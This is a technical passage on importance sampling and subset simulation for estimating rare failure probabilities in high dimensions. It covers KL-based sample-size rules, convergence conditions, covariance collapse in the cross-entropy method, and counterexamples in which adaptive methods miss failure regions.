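| Coordinates d | Mean shifted by 0.1 | Standard deviation 10% too large | Standard deviation 10% too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 784 | 0.0004 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

A proposal that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide, because its weights can have infinite variance. This happens even with a single coordinate when the proposal's standard deviation is below about 0.71 times the nominal one. The ratio p²/q is proportional to e^(−x²(1 − 1/(2σ²))), which stops shrinking for large x once σ² is ½ or less.

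In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for a standard normal nominal distribution and a Gaussian proposal with any mean and covariance. The weights have infinite variance if the proposal's variance is below ½ in even one direction, however many dimensions there are. The estimate can still have finite variance for some failure sets. For instance, if all failures lie within a bounded region, the failure-restricted weights are bounded, so their variance is finite.

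### About exp(KL) draws

The number of draws a given proposal needs is roughly the exponential of a KL divergence. This rule, due to Chatterjee and Diaconis, has a precise form with an error term. The ratio of the failure distribution to the proposal, r(x) = q\*(x)/q(x), equals the failure-restricted weight divided by p(A), so the estimate divided by the true probability is the average of r over the sample. L denotes the KL divergence of the failure distribution from the proposal, which is the average of ln r under q\*.

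A typical failure has ln r close to L, which means that the proposal produces failures like it about e^L times less often than the failure distribution does. It takes about e^L draws to see one. Chatterjee and Diaconis turn this reasoning into two bounds, in which all probabilities on the right are under q\*. If n = e^(L+t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E| estimate/p(A) − 1 | ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√P( ln r > L + t/2 ).

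If instead n = e^(L−t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P( estimate ≥ (1−δ)·p(A) ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P( ln r ≤ L − t/2 )/(1−δ).

Both bounds become useful once t is large compared with s, the typical fluctuation of ln r around L. The first then shows that a sample of e^(L + O(s)) is large enough to be accurate on average, and the second shows that the estimate from a sample of e^(L − O(s)) is very likely too low, where O(s) stands for some multiple of s.

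With the shifted camera noise, ln r under the failure distribution has mean 0.005d and variance 0.01d. At d = 784, L is 3.92 nats and s is 2.8, so e^L is about 50 draws, and the range L ± s corresponds to roughly 3 to 830 draws. The divergence L grows in proportion to d, but the fluctuation s grows only as √d. As the dimension rises, s therefore shrinks relative to L, and the rule becomes sharper on a logarithmic scale.

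The older way to choose a sample size uses the variance. It requires n to be large compared with the relative second moment, E[Z²]/E[Z]², where Z is the failure-restricted weight. This ratio is also the average of r under q\*, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^L. In the camera example it is e^(0.01d), the square of e^L. At d = 784, the ratio is about 2,500, while e^L is about 50.

| Error in all 784 coordinates | KL divergence, nats | exp(KL) | Relative second moment |
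|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.1 | 3.92 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Standard deviation 10% too large | 6.69 | 800 | 161,000 |
| Standard deviation 10% too small | 9.35 | 11,500 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| Standard deviation 30% too small | 128 | 6 × 10⁵⁵ | infinite |

The gap also occurs with non-Gaussian distributions. Chatterjee and Diaconis give formulas for using draws from one binomial distribution to learn about another. If the proposal is the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target is the number in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the formula based on the KL divergence gives about 3,700 draws and the one based on the second moment gives about 2.8 million.

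The two numbers differ because a small part of the failure distribution can dominate the second moment. In the camera example at d = 784, half of the second moment comes from failures that account for only 0.26% of the failure probability. A run that samples none of these failures misses very little of the failure probability, so Chatterjee and Diaconis regard the variance as a poor measure of accuracy for such problems. They also prove that the variance computed from the sample can be small long before the estimate has converged.

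Still, 50 draws are too few to plan on. A typical run of 50 gives less than half of the true probability, because e^L is only the sample size at which the estimate starts to work. The bounds don't help much in choosing a larger number. To guarantee an average error of 10%, the first bound requires about 650 million draws, but a calculation from the second moment puts the sufficient number at 254,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the best constants. In practice, the KL divergence is good for ruling out hopeless proposals, and the second moment, where it is finite and known, is better for setting a sample size.

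The second moment of the weights is seldom known. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves that a sample much smaller than the second moment cannot be relied on to estimate it. In one example, he estimates the second moment from 100 million draws, with N(0,1) as the proposal and N(3.5,1) as the target. The estimate implies a requirement of about 10,000 samples, while the exact second moment, e^12.25, implies 173,000. The estimate is too low because most of the second moment comes from values around 7, and a standard normal variable exceeds 7 about once in 10¹² draws.

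When the second moment of the weights is infinite, only the KL divergence can still indicate how many samples are needed. Sanz-Alonso notes that the mean squared error can be infinite even though errors are small with overwhelming probability. In one dimension, a proposal whose standard deviation is 30% too small gives weights with infinite variance, but the KL divergence is only 0.16 nats, so even a short run usually gives a reasonable answer.

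Computing the KL divergence requires the failure distribution, which the tester is trying to learn about. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that this limits the practical value of their theorem.

### The exact condition

Their bounds also leave a wide range of sample sizes undecided. For the camera noise at d = 3,072, one fluctuation on either side of L extends from about 18,000 draws to 1.2 billion. Beh and colleagues close this gap with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. They consider a sequence of problems in which the dimension, the failure set, both distributions and the number of draws may all change. Let Y be a draw from the failure distribution. Then

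estimate/p(A) → 1 if and only if r(Y)/n → 0,

where both limits are in probability. Put another way, take any fixed fraction of n, however small. The share of the failure distribution on which r exceeds that fraction must shrink to zero.

The proof uses the identity r(x)·q(x) = q\*(x). The estimate divided by p(A) is a sum of n terms, r(xᵢ)/n, with expected value 1. For any small ε, the identity implies that the terms larger than ε contribute exactly P(r(Y) > εn) to that expected value, where Y is drawn from q\*. If this contribution does not vanish, a fixed part of the expected value comes from single draws that each change the result by more than ε, so the sum cannot converge to 1. Beh and colleagues prove this direction with a classical limit theorem for sums of many small independent terms.

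Now suppose the contribution does vanish. The expected number of terms above ε is at most P(r(Y) > εn)/ε, so a run is unlikely to contain any. The expected total of the remaining terms tends to 1. The variance of that total is at most the average of r(Y)/n over the cases where r(Y)/n is no larger than ε, and this average tends to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the sum is then close to 1 with high probability.

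The condition is more informative than a single threshold. The table shows how much of the failure distribution has r above n in the camera example.

| Draws n, at d = 784 | Share of the failure distribution with r > n |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 830 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% |

The chance that a run contains any draw with r above n is smaller than this share, so nearly every long run misses that part of the failure probability. This is also missed mass, but it lies along the edges of a region the sample has reached.

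Beh and colleagues also work out what the condition means for the KL divergence. If the fluctuations of ln r have no upper limit, as in this example, a sample of size e^(L+t) is enough only if t grows faster than s. If t is a fixed multiple of s, the sample misses a fixed share of the failure distribution.

A run may not have converged even if every draw is a failure, as in the camera example. The failure rate does give a lower bound on the divergence L, because Beh and colleagues prove that q(A), the chance that a draw from the proposal is a failure, is at least e^(−L). If only one draw in a thousand is a failure, L is therefore at least 6.9 nats.

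### Failures beyond a plane

Importance sampling can still work in high dimension. Suppose that x has the distribution N(0,I) in d dimensions and the system fails beyond a plane at distance α from the origin, so A is the set of x with u·x ≥ α for some unit vector u. If the tester moves the mean of the proposal to αu, the weight depends on x only through u·x, a single normal variable, because p and q agree in the other d − 1 directions and cancel there. For α = 4, the relative standard error with 10,000 draws is therefore 2.1%, the same as in the one-dimensional calculation for the upper tail, whether d is 1, 784 or a million.

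If the direction u weights all 784 coordinates equally, this proposal shifts each of them by 4/28, or about 0.14. That is more than the 0.1 shift that ruined the estimate in the camera example, but that shift was unrelated to failure, while these shifts together move the draws to where the system fails.

In structural engineering problems with many uncertain Gaussian parameters, a common method centres the proposal on *design points*, the most probable failures. *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* by Au and Beck (2002) reported that this method works in high dimension if the covariance around each design point stays close to the identity matrix, the nominal covariance. The 10% errors in the tables show how small the departure from the identity must be when it affects every direction.

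They also found that proposals built around randomly generated failures generally do not work. When the failure region lies beyond a plane in 784 dimensions, a random failure has ordinary N(0,1) values in the 783 directions that do not affect failure, so it lies about 28 units from the design point. A proposal centred on it shifts all those directions for no benefit and requires about 10¹⁷⁰ draws (392 nats). A tester who searches for failures and centres a proposal on the first one found makes this mistake.

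In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) test a shift to the most probable failure on a random process with two variables. Simulating it in 2,000 time steps takes 4,000 Gaussian inputs. They use 100,000 simulated paths for each estimate and reduce the noise strength ε from 10 to 0.01, which lowers the estimated failure probability from 0.19 to 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. They prove that the relative standard deviation grows only as ε^(−1/4), so noise 10,000 times weaker makes it ten times larger. The required sample size implied by the KL divergence grows at the same rate.

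This good behaviour depends on a smooth failure boundary and a single most probable failure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is hard to verify in high dimension.

How close to the right direction must the shift be? For a Gaussian proposal with mean μ and covariance Σ, the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(q\*‖q) = KL(q\*‖g) + C + ½(μ − μ_A)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − μ_A).

Here μ_A is the mean of the failure distribution, and g is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as that distribution. The first term remains whichever Gaussian is used. C comes from error in the covariance, and the last term comes from error in the mean. With Σ equal to the identity, an error of 0.1 in each of 784 coordinates of the mean adds 3.92 nats, as in the camera example, and multiplies the required sample size by about 50. Estimating the covariance from samples during adaptation can introduce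 errors in many directions at once.

Beh and colleagues apply this formula to the plane. At α = 4, pointing the shift 10° away from u adds 0.27 nats to the divergence, and 30° adds 2.4 nats, which multiplies the required sample size by 11. The divergence added by a given angle grows roughly as α², so as failures become rarer, the divergence grows without limit unless the angle shrinks to zero.

### When plain Monte Carlo may converge faster

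The Gaussian g has the smallest divergence from the failure distribution of any Gaussian. For failures beyond a plane, it is centred slightly inside the failure set and is very narrow along u. At α = 4, its mean and variance in that direction are 4.23 and 0.047, and its divergence is 0.38 nats, compared with 1.46 for the simple shift to 4u. As α grows, the divergence tends to ½·ln(2π/e), or about 0.42 nats. By the exact condition, the estimate therefore converges as long as n tends to infinity at any rate, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs n to be large compared with 1/p(A). It is an open question whether anything similar holds for failure sets of other shapes.

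This narrowness gives the failure-restricted weights infinite variance. A variance of 0.047 is far below ½, and the failure set extends without limit along u, so nothing cuts off the largest weights. Beh and colleagues call the result puzzling, since the Gaussian that is best for convergence has very poor tails, while every failure has the same weight in plain Monte Carlo.

For any fixed α, infinite variance makes the error shrink more slowly than plain Monte Carlo's rate of 1/√n, so plain Monte Carlo must eventually become more accurate. Beh and colleagues conjecture that plain Monte Carlo may also converge faster when α and n grow together, provided that n·p(A) tends to infinity. Plain Monte Carlo already samples many failures in that regime, so the conjecture does not weaken the case for importance sampling where it is most needed. It is, however, a reason not to choose a proposal by KL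 divergence alone. The shift to 4u has about one more nat of divergence, but its variance is finite and small.

### Nominal and intrinsic dimension

The number of coordinates is thus a poor guide to the number of draws needed. *Importance Sampling* by Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) reviews the common claim that the method suffers from a curse of dimensionality and calls it vacuous without a definition of "dimension". The paper considers Bayesian problems in which the proposal is the distribution of some unknowns before the data arrive and the target is their distribution afterwards. The *nominal dimension* is the smaller of the number of unknowns and the number of data values. The *intrinsic dimension* measures how informative the data are relative to what was known before. Agapiou and colleagues show that the second moment of the weights, which they use to measure how many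 draws importance sampling needs, follows the intrinsic dimension. Sanz-Alonso similarly notes that distributions tend to be further apart in larger spaces but need not be.

A simple case shows how the two dimensions can differ. Suppose each unknown is N(0,1) and the tester observes it with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. The divergence of the updated distribution from the original one, averaged over possible observations, is ½·ln(1 + 1/τ²) nats per unknown. This is 0.35 nats when τ = 1 and 6.9 nats when τ = 0.001, so one precisely observed unknown adds about as much divergence as 20 roughly observed ones. An unknown adds no divergence if the data carry no information about it.

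The τ = 1 simulations in *Obstacles to high dimensional particle filtering* indicate that a successful filter needs at least 10¹¹ draws for 200 unknowns. By the exp(KL) rule, an accurate estimate would take about 10³⁰ draws. The camera example has nearly four times as many coordinates, but its exp(KL) is only 50. Bengtsson and colleagues likewise find no collapse when the observations depend on a bounded number of independent combinations of the unknowns, however many unknowns there are. Weather models can have a billion unknowns, so whether the method is worth trying in forecasting depends on how many such combinations affect the observations.

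The number of draws needed to estimate a failure probability depends on how well the proposal matches the failure distribution, so the shape of the failure set matters too. Suppose the proposal is again 10% too wide in all 784 coordinates, but the system now fails whenever the input has a length of 31 or more. The failure probability is 0.000014. About 39% of the proposal's draws are failures, the relative second moment is only 6.5, and 10,000 draws give a relative standard error of 2.4%. In the camera example, where the length of the noise vector was irrelevant to failure, the same proposal would have needed 16 million draws for a relative standard error of 10%.

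If errors occur in every coordinate, a tester must set each one more precisely as the number of coordinates grows. Under the rule n ≈ e^L, a million draws correspond to L = 13.8 nats. If the proposal has the right covariance and its mean is off by the same amount in every coordinate, this allows an error of at most 0.19 standard deviations per coordinate for a 784-pixel image. The limit falls to 0.09 for 3,072 values and 0.014 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image. Errors in the spread must be smaller still, about 1% in the last case. These are upper limits, because estimates only start to become usable at about e^L draws.

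## Building a proposal, and how adaptation loses failure regions

A tester who does not know where a system fails has to find out from trial runs, so a proposal can only cover the failures that those runs lead to. Most methods for building a proposal require a measure of how close each run came to failure, not just whether it failed. This *severity score*, s(x), rises as the system gets closer to failure and is at least 0 when it fails. For a simulated car, the score could be a minimum safe distance minus the closest distance to another vehicle. Structural engineers use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it the *limit-state function*.

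### Starting from the most probable failure

The simplest method is to centre the proposal on the most probable failure, which for standard normal inputs is the shortest x with s(x) ≥ 0. If the severity score has a gradient, an optimiser can often find this point even with many inputs. *Large deviation theory-based adaptive importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions* (Tong and Stadler, 2022) then uses the first and second derivatives there to pick a few directions in which to adjust the proposal further, and keeps the nominal distribution in all the others. The method assumes that the optimisation problem has a unique solution.

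If there are several failure regions, the optimiser usually stops in one of them, and the tester has to restart it elsewhere to find the others. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, use a standard test problem with two inputs and four failure regions. Two regions start at a distance of 4 from the origin and the other two at 4.21, so only the closer pair contains a most probable failure. A search for the most probable failures can therefore miss the more distant pair, which holds about 40% of the total failure probability of 0.000064.

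### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* adapts the proposal in rounds, using the weighted draws from each round to fit the proposal for the next. The tester first chooses a family of distributions q_v, such as all Gaussians, where v stands for the mean and covariance. The aim is to find the member of the family with the smallest KL divergence of the failure distribution from it. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, derive the fitting rule by splitting the divergence in two:

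KL(q\*‖q_v) = Σ q\*(x)·ln q\*(x) − Σ q\*(x)·ln q_v(x).

The first sum does not depend on v, so the tester only has to maximise the second. Since q\*(x) is p(x)·I(x)/p(A), this is the same as maximising

Σ p(x)·I(x)·ln q_v(x),

and the unknown p(A) drops out. With draws xᵢ from any current proposal, the average of w(xᵢ)·I(xᵢ)·ln q_v(xᵢ) estimates this sum. Maximising that average is ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, except that each failure counts in proportion to its weight. For a Gaussian family, the new mean is the weighted average of the failures and the new covariance is their weighted covariance.

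The first round normally contains no failures to fit. The method therefore uses intermediate thresholds of severity:

1. Draw n inputs from the current proposal, starting with the nominal distribution, and run the system on each.
2. Find the severity that a fixed share of the draws exceeds, typically 5% to 10%. This is the intermediate threshold.
3. Refit the proposal to the draws above the threshold, using their importance weights.
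4. Repeat until the threshold reaches 0, when at least that share of the draws are failures.
5. Draw a final sample from the last proposal and compute the ordinary importance sampling estimate from it.

The table shows these steps for a single standard normal input that causes failure when it is 4 or above. The share is 10%, and the values are calculated exactly, so they have no sampling noise.

| Round | Mean of proposal | Standard deviation | 10% of draws exceed |
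|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.41 | 2.28 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.31 | 3.03 |
| 4 | 3.31 | 0.26 | 3.65 |
| 5 | 3.89 | 0.23 | 4.19 |

By the fifth round, 32% of the draws are failures, compared with one in 32,000 under the nominal distribution. However, since the second round, the proposal's standard deviation has been below 0.71, the level it must exceed for the weights to have finite variance.

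Because the final sample is fresh, the estimate is unbiased even if the fitting went wrong, as long as the last proposal has positive density on the whole failure set. Every Gaussian with a full-rank covariance satisfies this condition, including N(4,1) in the two-tail example, where the typical estimate was still only one sixth of the true value.

### One Gaussian for two regions

In that example, the system fails at 4 or above and at −3.6 or below. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 3.0, so its centre lies in the safe region between the two failure regions. About 37% of its draws are failures, but only 1.5% land in the upper region, which holds 17% of the failure probability. With 10,000 draws, the relative standard error is still tolerable at 3.9%, compared with 2.5% for the equal mixture of two Gaussians.

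But the tester has to fit this Gaussian to samples. If the draws above an intermediate threshold all come from one side, the fitted Gaussian is narrow and the next round is unlikely to reach the other side. Here the first round includes both sides if the severity score rises equally fast in each direction, because the top 10% of draws then lie above 1.88 or below −1.48. A mixture can give each region its own Gaussian, but only if the draws have reached that region.

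### How an intermediate threshold drops a region

Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, test a problem in which a region disappears in this way. There are two standard normal inputs, and a number z controls how rare failure is. With z = 4.5, the severity score is the larger of

x₂ − 3.5 − e^(−x₁²/10) − (x₁/5)⁴ and x₁x₂ − 10.125.

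The system fails in three regions: above the origin, at the upper right and at the lower left. Each region starts at a distance of 4.5 from the origin. The upper two meet, so draws can spread from one to the other, but the lower-left region is separate from both.

The first expression rises steadily with x₂, while the second stays low until both inputs are large. At an intermediate threshold of −2, the upper part therefore starts at a distance of 2.5 from the origin and the lower-left part at 4.03. The inputs above that threshold have a total nominal probability of about 0.008. About 1/400 of that probability lies in the lower-left part, compared with 24% at the failure threshold. A round that fits the proposal to a few hundred draws will often have none from the lower left, and the refitted proposal then makes such draws even rarer.

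Gao and Karniadakis used the *improved cross-entropy method* as their baseline. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth function of severity, so every draw contributes to the fit. They ran it with a three-component mixture, and also ran their own "safe" version, which starts from a heavy-tailed distribution. The table gives the error of the average estimate over 50 runs and the standard deviation between runs, as a percentage of that average.

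| z | Standard method: error | Standard method: spread | Safe version: error | Safe version: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% | 61% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% | 8.4% | 15% |

As failures become rarer, the standard method's error grows, but its results vary less between runs. At z = 4.5, the error matches the lower-left region's share of the failure probability. The runs agree closely because nearly all of them miss that region, so a tester who repeated the procedure would be falsely reassured. Using six components instead of three gave an average error of 31%.

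### How uneven weights ruin the covariance

Adaptation can also fail when there is only one failure region. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020) test the cross-entropy method in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*. Their failure region lies beyond a plane at distance 3 from the origin and has a probability of 0.00135 in any number of dimensions. With a full covariance matrix, the method is already noticeably wrong in about 15 dimensions. In 30 dimensions, estimates that each use about 8,300 runs of the system average 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, more than 20,000 times too low. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of runs has a relative standard error of 30%.

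In 100 dimensions, the method did not reach the failure threshold within ten rounds. With other settings it finished, but its estimates were often below 10⁻¹⁰, so finishing is not evidence of success. When El Masri and colleagues supplied the correct covariance and fitted only the mean, the method worked well up to 60 dimensions, the highest they plotted.

A covariance matrix in 30 dimensions has 465 separate entries, and a first round of 1,000 draws leaves only 100 above the 10% threshold to estimate them. The true variance is 1 in the 29 directions that do not affect failure, but sampling error alone typically shrinks the fitted variance to about 0.2 in the narrowest of these directions, below the limit of ½ for finite-variance weights. Errors across the whole matrix add about 4 nats to the KL divergence, which multiplies the required number of draws by about 50. The second round therefore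 has uneven weights, and fewer draws effectively determine the next covariance.

Eventually one draw may carry nearly all the weight. The weighted mean is then close to that draw, and the weighted covariance shrinks towards zero. This is called *covariance collapse*. Even with equal weights, k draws vary in at most k − 1 dimensions.

Beh, Morio and Simatos (2025), in *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, prove how many draws a good covariance estimate needs. They simplify the problem by treating the mean μ of the failure distribution as known. Let r(x) again be the ratio of the failure distribution to the proposal. A draw x contributes the matrix (r(x)/n)·(x−μ)(x−μ)ᵀ, which adds r(x)·|x−μ|²/n to the variance along the line from μ to x. In high dimension |x−μ|² is close to d, so a single draw adds about r(x)·d/n to a variance that should be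 around 1. The result depends on the largest such term,

M = (d/n) · max r(xᵢ).

As the dimension grows, the fitted covariance converges to the right one if M tends to zero, and its relative error tends to infinity if M does. With equal weights, n only has to be a large multiple of d, but here n/d must also be large compared with the largest ratio in the sample.

How large that ratio gets depends on λ, the proposal's variance in its narrowest direction. Suppose that λ is below 1 and that this direction has nothing to do with failure. The ratio then grows as e^(x²(1/λ − 1)/2), where x is the coordinate in that direction. Among n draws, the largest x² is about 2λ·ln n, so the largest ratio is about n^(1−λ). This makes M about d/n^λ, which is small only if n is much larger than

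d^(1/λ).

In 100 dimensions, that is 10,000 draws for λ = 0.5 and 10¹⁰ for λ = 0.2. Beh, Morio and Simatos prove that, on this scale, the rule is always sufficient and is also necessary when the narrow directions are unrelated to failure. In some cases it is necessary even when the proposal is narrow in exactly the right direction.

The cross-entropy method moves its proposal toward the failure distribution, but the closer the proposal gets, the worse its draws become for estimating the next covariance. This is because the failure distribution can be very narrow in one direction. Failures beyond a plane at distance 4, for example, have a variance of only 0.047 perpendicular to the plane.

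The theorem requires that failure depends on a bounded number of directions and that its probability does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows, so it does not strictly cover ever rarer failures. Beh, Morio and Simatos also ran simulations in 100 and 334 dimensions with failure probabilities between 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. With a full covariance matrix and 5,000 or 10,000 draws per fit, the basic cross-entropy method either failed to converge or had a relative error close to 100%. Variants that adjusted the variance in only one direction did better when that direction was the mean of the fitted draws. The best variants also had the largest λ, although nobody had designed them to make λ large.

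### What the remedies assume

El Masri and colleagues had proposed that choice of direction. Their version fits the variance only along the line from the origin to the weighted mean of the draws above the threshold, and leaves it at 1 in every other direction. In 100 dimensions, this reduces the number of fitted parameters from 5,150 to 101. With about 8,100 runs of the system, the root-mean-square error for failures beyond the plane is 4.4% of the true probability in 100 dimensions and 12.6% in 300. The method assumes a single failure region. If a system fails at both 10 and −10, the mean of the failures is 0 and gives no direction.

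Uribe and colleagues allow several directions, which they choose from gradients of the severity score. Their method suits systems whose severity varies mainly along a few directions. It also needs a score that the tester can differentiate, which rules out many simulators.

Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, use a mixture of Gaussians with restricted covariances to cover several failure regions in high dimension. Each component has its own variances in a few fitted directions and one shared variance in the rest. They used eight components, each with eight fitted directions. In 200 dimensions, full covariance matrices for eight components have about 160,000 entries, while the restricted ones need about 13,000 numbers. The method assumes that each region differs from the nominal distribution in only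 a few directions, and that the early rounds reach every region.

The first test problem has four failure regions in 40 or 60 dimensions, each beyond a plane at distance 3.5. The second is a vibrating system with two failure regions in 100 or 200 dimensions. For both problems, at both dimensions, the cross-entropy method's average estimate is within 3% of the true value with low-rank mixtures, but more than 99% too low with full covariance matrices.

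The third test simulates an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system with 202 random inputs. The aircraft can fail by hitting the ground or stalling. The low-rank mixture's estimate is 49% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 62 percentage points between runs. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 69,000 draws has a relative standard error of 15%, so the adaptive method gives a worse estimate. The full mixtures produced only stalls, yet they scored higher than the low-rank ones on a standard measure of how well generated samples cover real ones.

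Gao and Karniadakis's safe version deals with the early rounds instead. It takes all its initial draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, so they are more likely to reach distant failure regions before the proposal narrows. The share of heavy-tailed draws then falls towards zero. The fitting procedure starts with 20 components and removes those it does not need. The method assumes that the wide early draws land in every failure region, which is more likely in two dimensions than in many. Widely spread draws also have very uneven weights in high dimension, so Gao and Karniadakis make the tail lighter as the dimension grows. Mixing the nominal distribution into the proposal limits the weights, but does not help the tester find a distant region.

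Helal and Elvira's *subset adaptive importance sampling* runs several Gaussian proposals side by side. It assigns each draw to the proposal most likely to have produced it and refits each proposal only to the draws assigned to it, which makes the proposals less likely to all move to the same region. If the weights become too uneven, the method raises them to a power below 1 before fitting, and it also pulls each covariance towards equal variance in every direction. It assumes that there are enough starting proposals, spread widely enough, to reach all the failure regions. On the problem with four regions, it found all four, while a cross-entropy method found only the closer two.

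The table compares the remedies with plain Monte Carlo at the same number of draws. Where it lists two error figures, the first is the error of the average estimate and the second is the spread between runs.

| Remedy | Dimensions | Regions | Failure probability | Error | Draws | Plain Monte Carlo, relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean (El Masri and colleagues) | 300 | 1 | 0.00135 | −0.8% ± 12.6% | 8,100 | 30% |
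| Low-rank mixture (Kruse and colleagues) | 60 | 4 | 0.00093 | +0.1% ± 2.7% | 30,000 | 19% |
| Low-rank mixture, vibrating system | 200 | 2 | 0.00094 | +0.4% ± 3.1% | 30,000 | 19% |
| Low-rank mixture, F-16 | 202 | 2 | 0.00061 | −49% ± 62% | 69,000 | 15% |
| Heavy-tailed start (Gao and Karniadakis) | 2 | 3 | 0.00001 | 8.4% ± 15% | about 3,200 | about 550% |
| Subset adaptive (Helal and Elvira) | 2 | 4 | 0.000064 | 4.5% (root mean square) | about 8,000 | 140% |
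| Subset adaptive, one plane | 80 | 1 | 0.00023 | −9% ± 6.5% | about 120,000 | 19% |

None of these tests combines many dimensions, several failure regions and a failure probability below one in ten thousand. The tests of low-rank mixtures come closest, but failures in those tests are common enough that 100,000 plain Monte Carlo draws can estimate their probability to within about 10%. For a language model, the proposal is usually an altered version of the model, and fitting it to early failures carries the same risk of missing other kinds of failure.

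### Splitting

*Splitting*, which engineers call *subset simulation*, also moves through intermediate severity levels but uses no importance weights, so weight degeneracy cannot occur. It writes the failure probability as a product. If F₁, F₂, …, F_T are the sets of inputs above successive thresholds, and F_T is the failure set A, then

p(A) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_T | F_{T−1}).

The tester draws a sample from the nominal distribution and keeps the most severe 10% or 20%. Each of these draws starts a *Markov chain*, a series of small random moves that the tester accepts or rejects so that the new draws follow the nominal distribution above the current severity threshold. Once the chains have refilled the sample, the tester again keeps the most severe draws. Five levels with a conditional probability of 10% each reach a failure probability of 0.00001 with a few thousand runs of the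 system. The tester must choose the moves carefully in high dimensions, where simple Markov chains become inefficient. Researchers have also used splitting on neural networks.

A region can disappear here in the same way as in the cross-entropy method. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, constructed a counterexample with two standard normal inputs. The severity score is the larger of two parts:

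- The first part is 0.1x₁ − 0.85 up to x₁ = 3.5, and x₁ − 4 beyond that.
- The second part is x₂ − 2.3 up to x₂ = 2, and 0.1x₂ − 0.5 beyond that.

The system therefore fails if x₁ is at least 4 or x₂ is at least 5. The right-hand region, where x₁ ≥ 4, holds 99% of the total failure probability of 0.000032. Near the origin, however, severity rises ten times faster with x₂ than with x₁. The next table gives the right-hand side's exact share of the nominal probability at each level. Each level before the last has a conditional probability of 20%.

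| Level | Severity threshold | Nominal probability above it | Right-hand share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 2 | −0.54 | 0.04 | 2.3% |
| 3 | −0.26 | 0.008 | 1.1% |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.0016 | 4.6% |
| 5 | −0.15 | 0.00032 | 19% |
| Failure | 0 | 0.000032 | 99% |

With 500 draws per level, 100 survive. At the third level, only about one of those 100 should be on the right, and often there are none. The Markov chains take small steps and cannot easily cross the less severe inputs between the two regions, so the sample seldom recovers a region it has lost. A run that has lost the right-hand region returns only the probability of the other region, so its estimate of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ is 111 times too low.

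Kanjilal and Bect (2026) repeated this test 10,000 times in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*. With 500 draws per level, the average estimate is 0.0000323, almost exactly right, but the root-mean-square error of the estimate's base-10 logarithm is 1.89, or a factor of 78. As in the two-tail example, a few very high estimates offset the many low ones, but here the high estimates are common enough to appear in the experiment. With 4,000 draws per level, the logarithmic error falls to 0.71, which is still a factor of five.

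Their remedy divides the inputs into bins by direction from the origin and sets a separate threshold in each, so that samples in one direction cannot crowd out those in the others. With 500 draws per level, two bins that separate the top from the right reduce the logarithmic error from 1.89 to 0.50 and require 6% more runs of the system. If the bins separate left from right, the error is 1.88, because the right-hand bin contains both the main failure region and half of the misleading slope. The tester therefore needs either some idea of where the failure regions are or enough bins to manage without that knowledge. The number of directions to cover grows quickly with the dimension. In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) propose another modification for chains that fail to reach every region.

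Breitung's second counterexample works without an abrupt change in the severity score, which depends on 1.5x₁² + x₂². The system fails when this sum exceeds 52. The input x₁ is normal, while x₂ is normal up to 3.5 but has a much heavier tail above that. At moderate levels, high severity is more likely to come from x₁ than from x₂, so the samples move toward failures caused by x₁, which have a total probability below 10⁻⁸. Large values of x₂ cause failures with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but samples at the early levels give little sign of the heavy tail.

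The usual error bars can mislead even where splitting works. Breitung ran it 500 times on a simple problem with two symmetrical failure regions and found that the estimates were strongly skewed. Their logarithms were close to normally distributed, so he considers a confidence interval meaningful if it is based on the logarithms, but not if it is based on the mean and standard deviation of the estimates.

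He also points out that the same failure set can have many different severity scores. In *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions*, Yang, Cao and colleagues study how the choice of score affects subset simulation for systems with several components, where an engineer may write each component's score in linear, exponential or scaled form. In the first counterexample, replacing the two parts with x₁ − 4 and x₂ − 5 leaves the failure set unchanged and removes the misleading slope. A simple check is therefore to rewrite the score without changing the failure set and run the method again. If the two estimates are very different, at least one of the runs has probably missed a region.

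## What the effective sample size measures and what it cannot show

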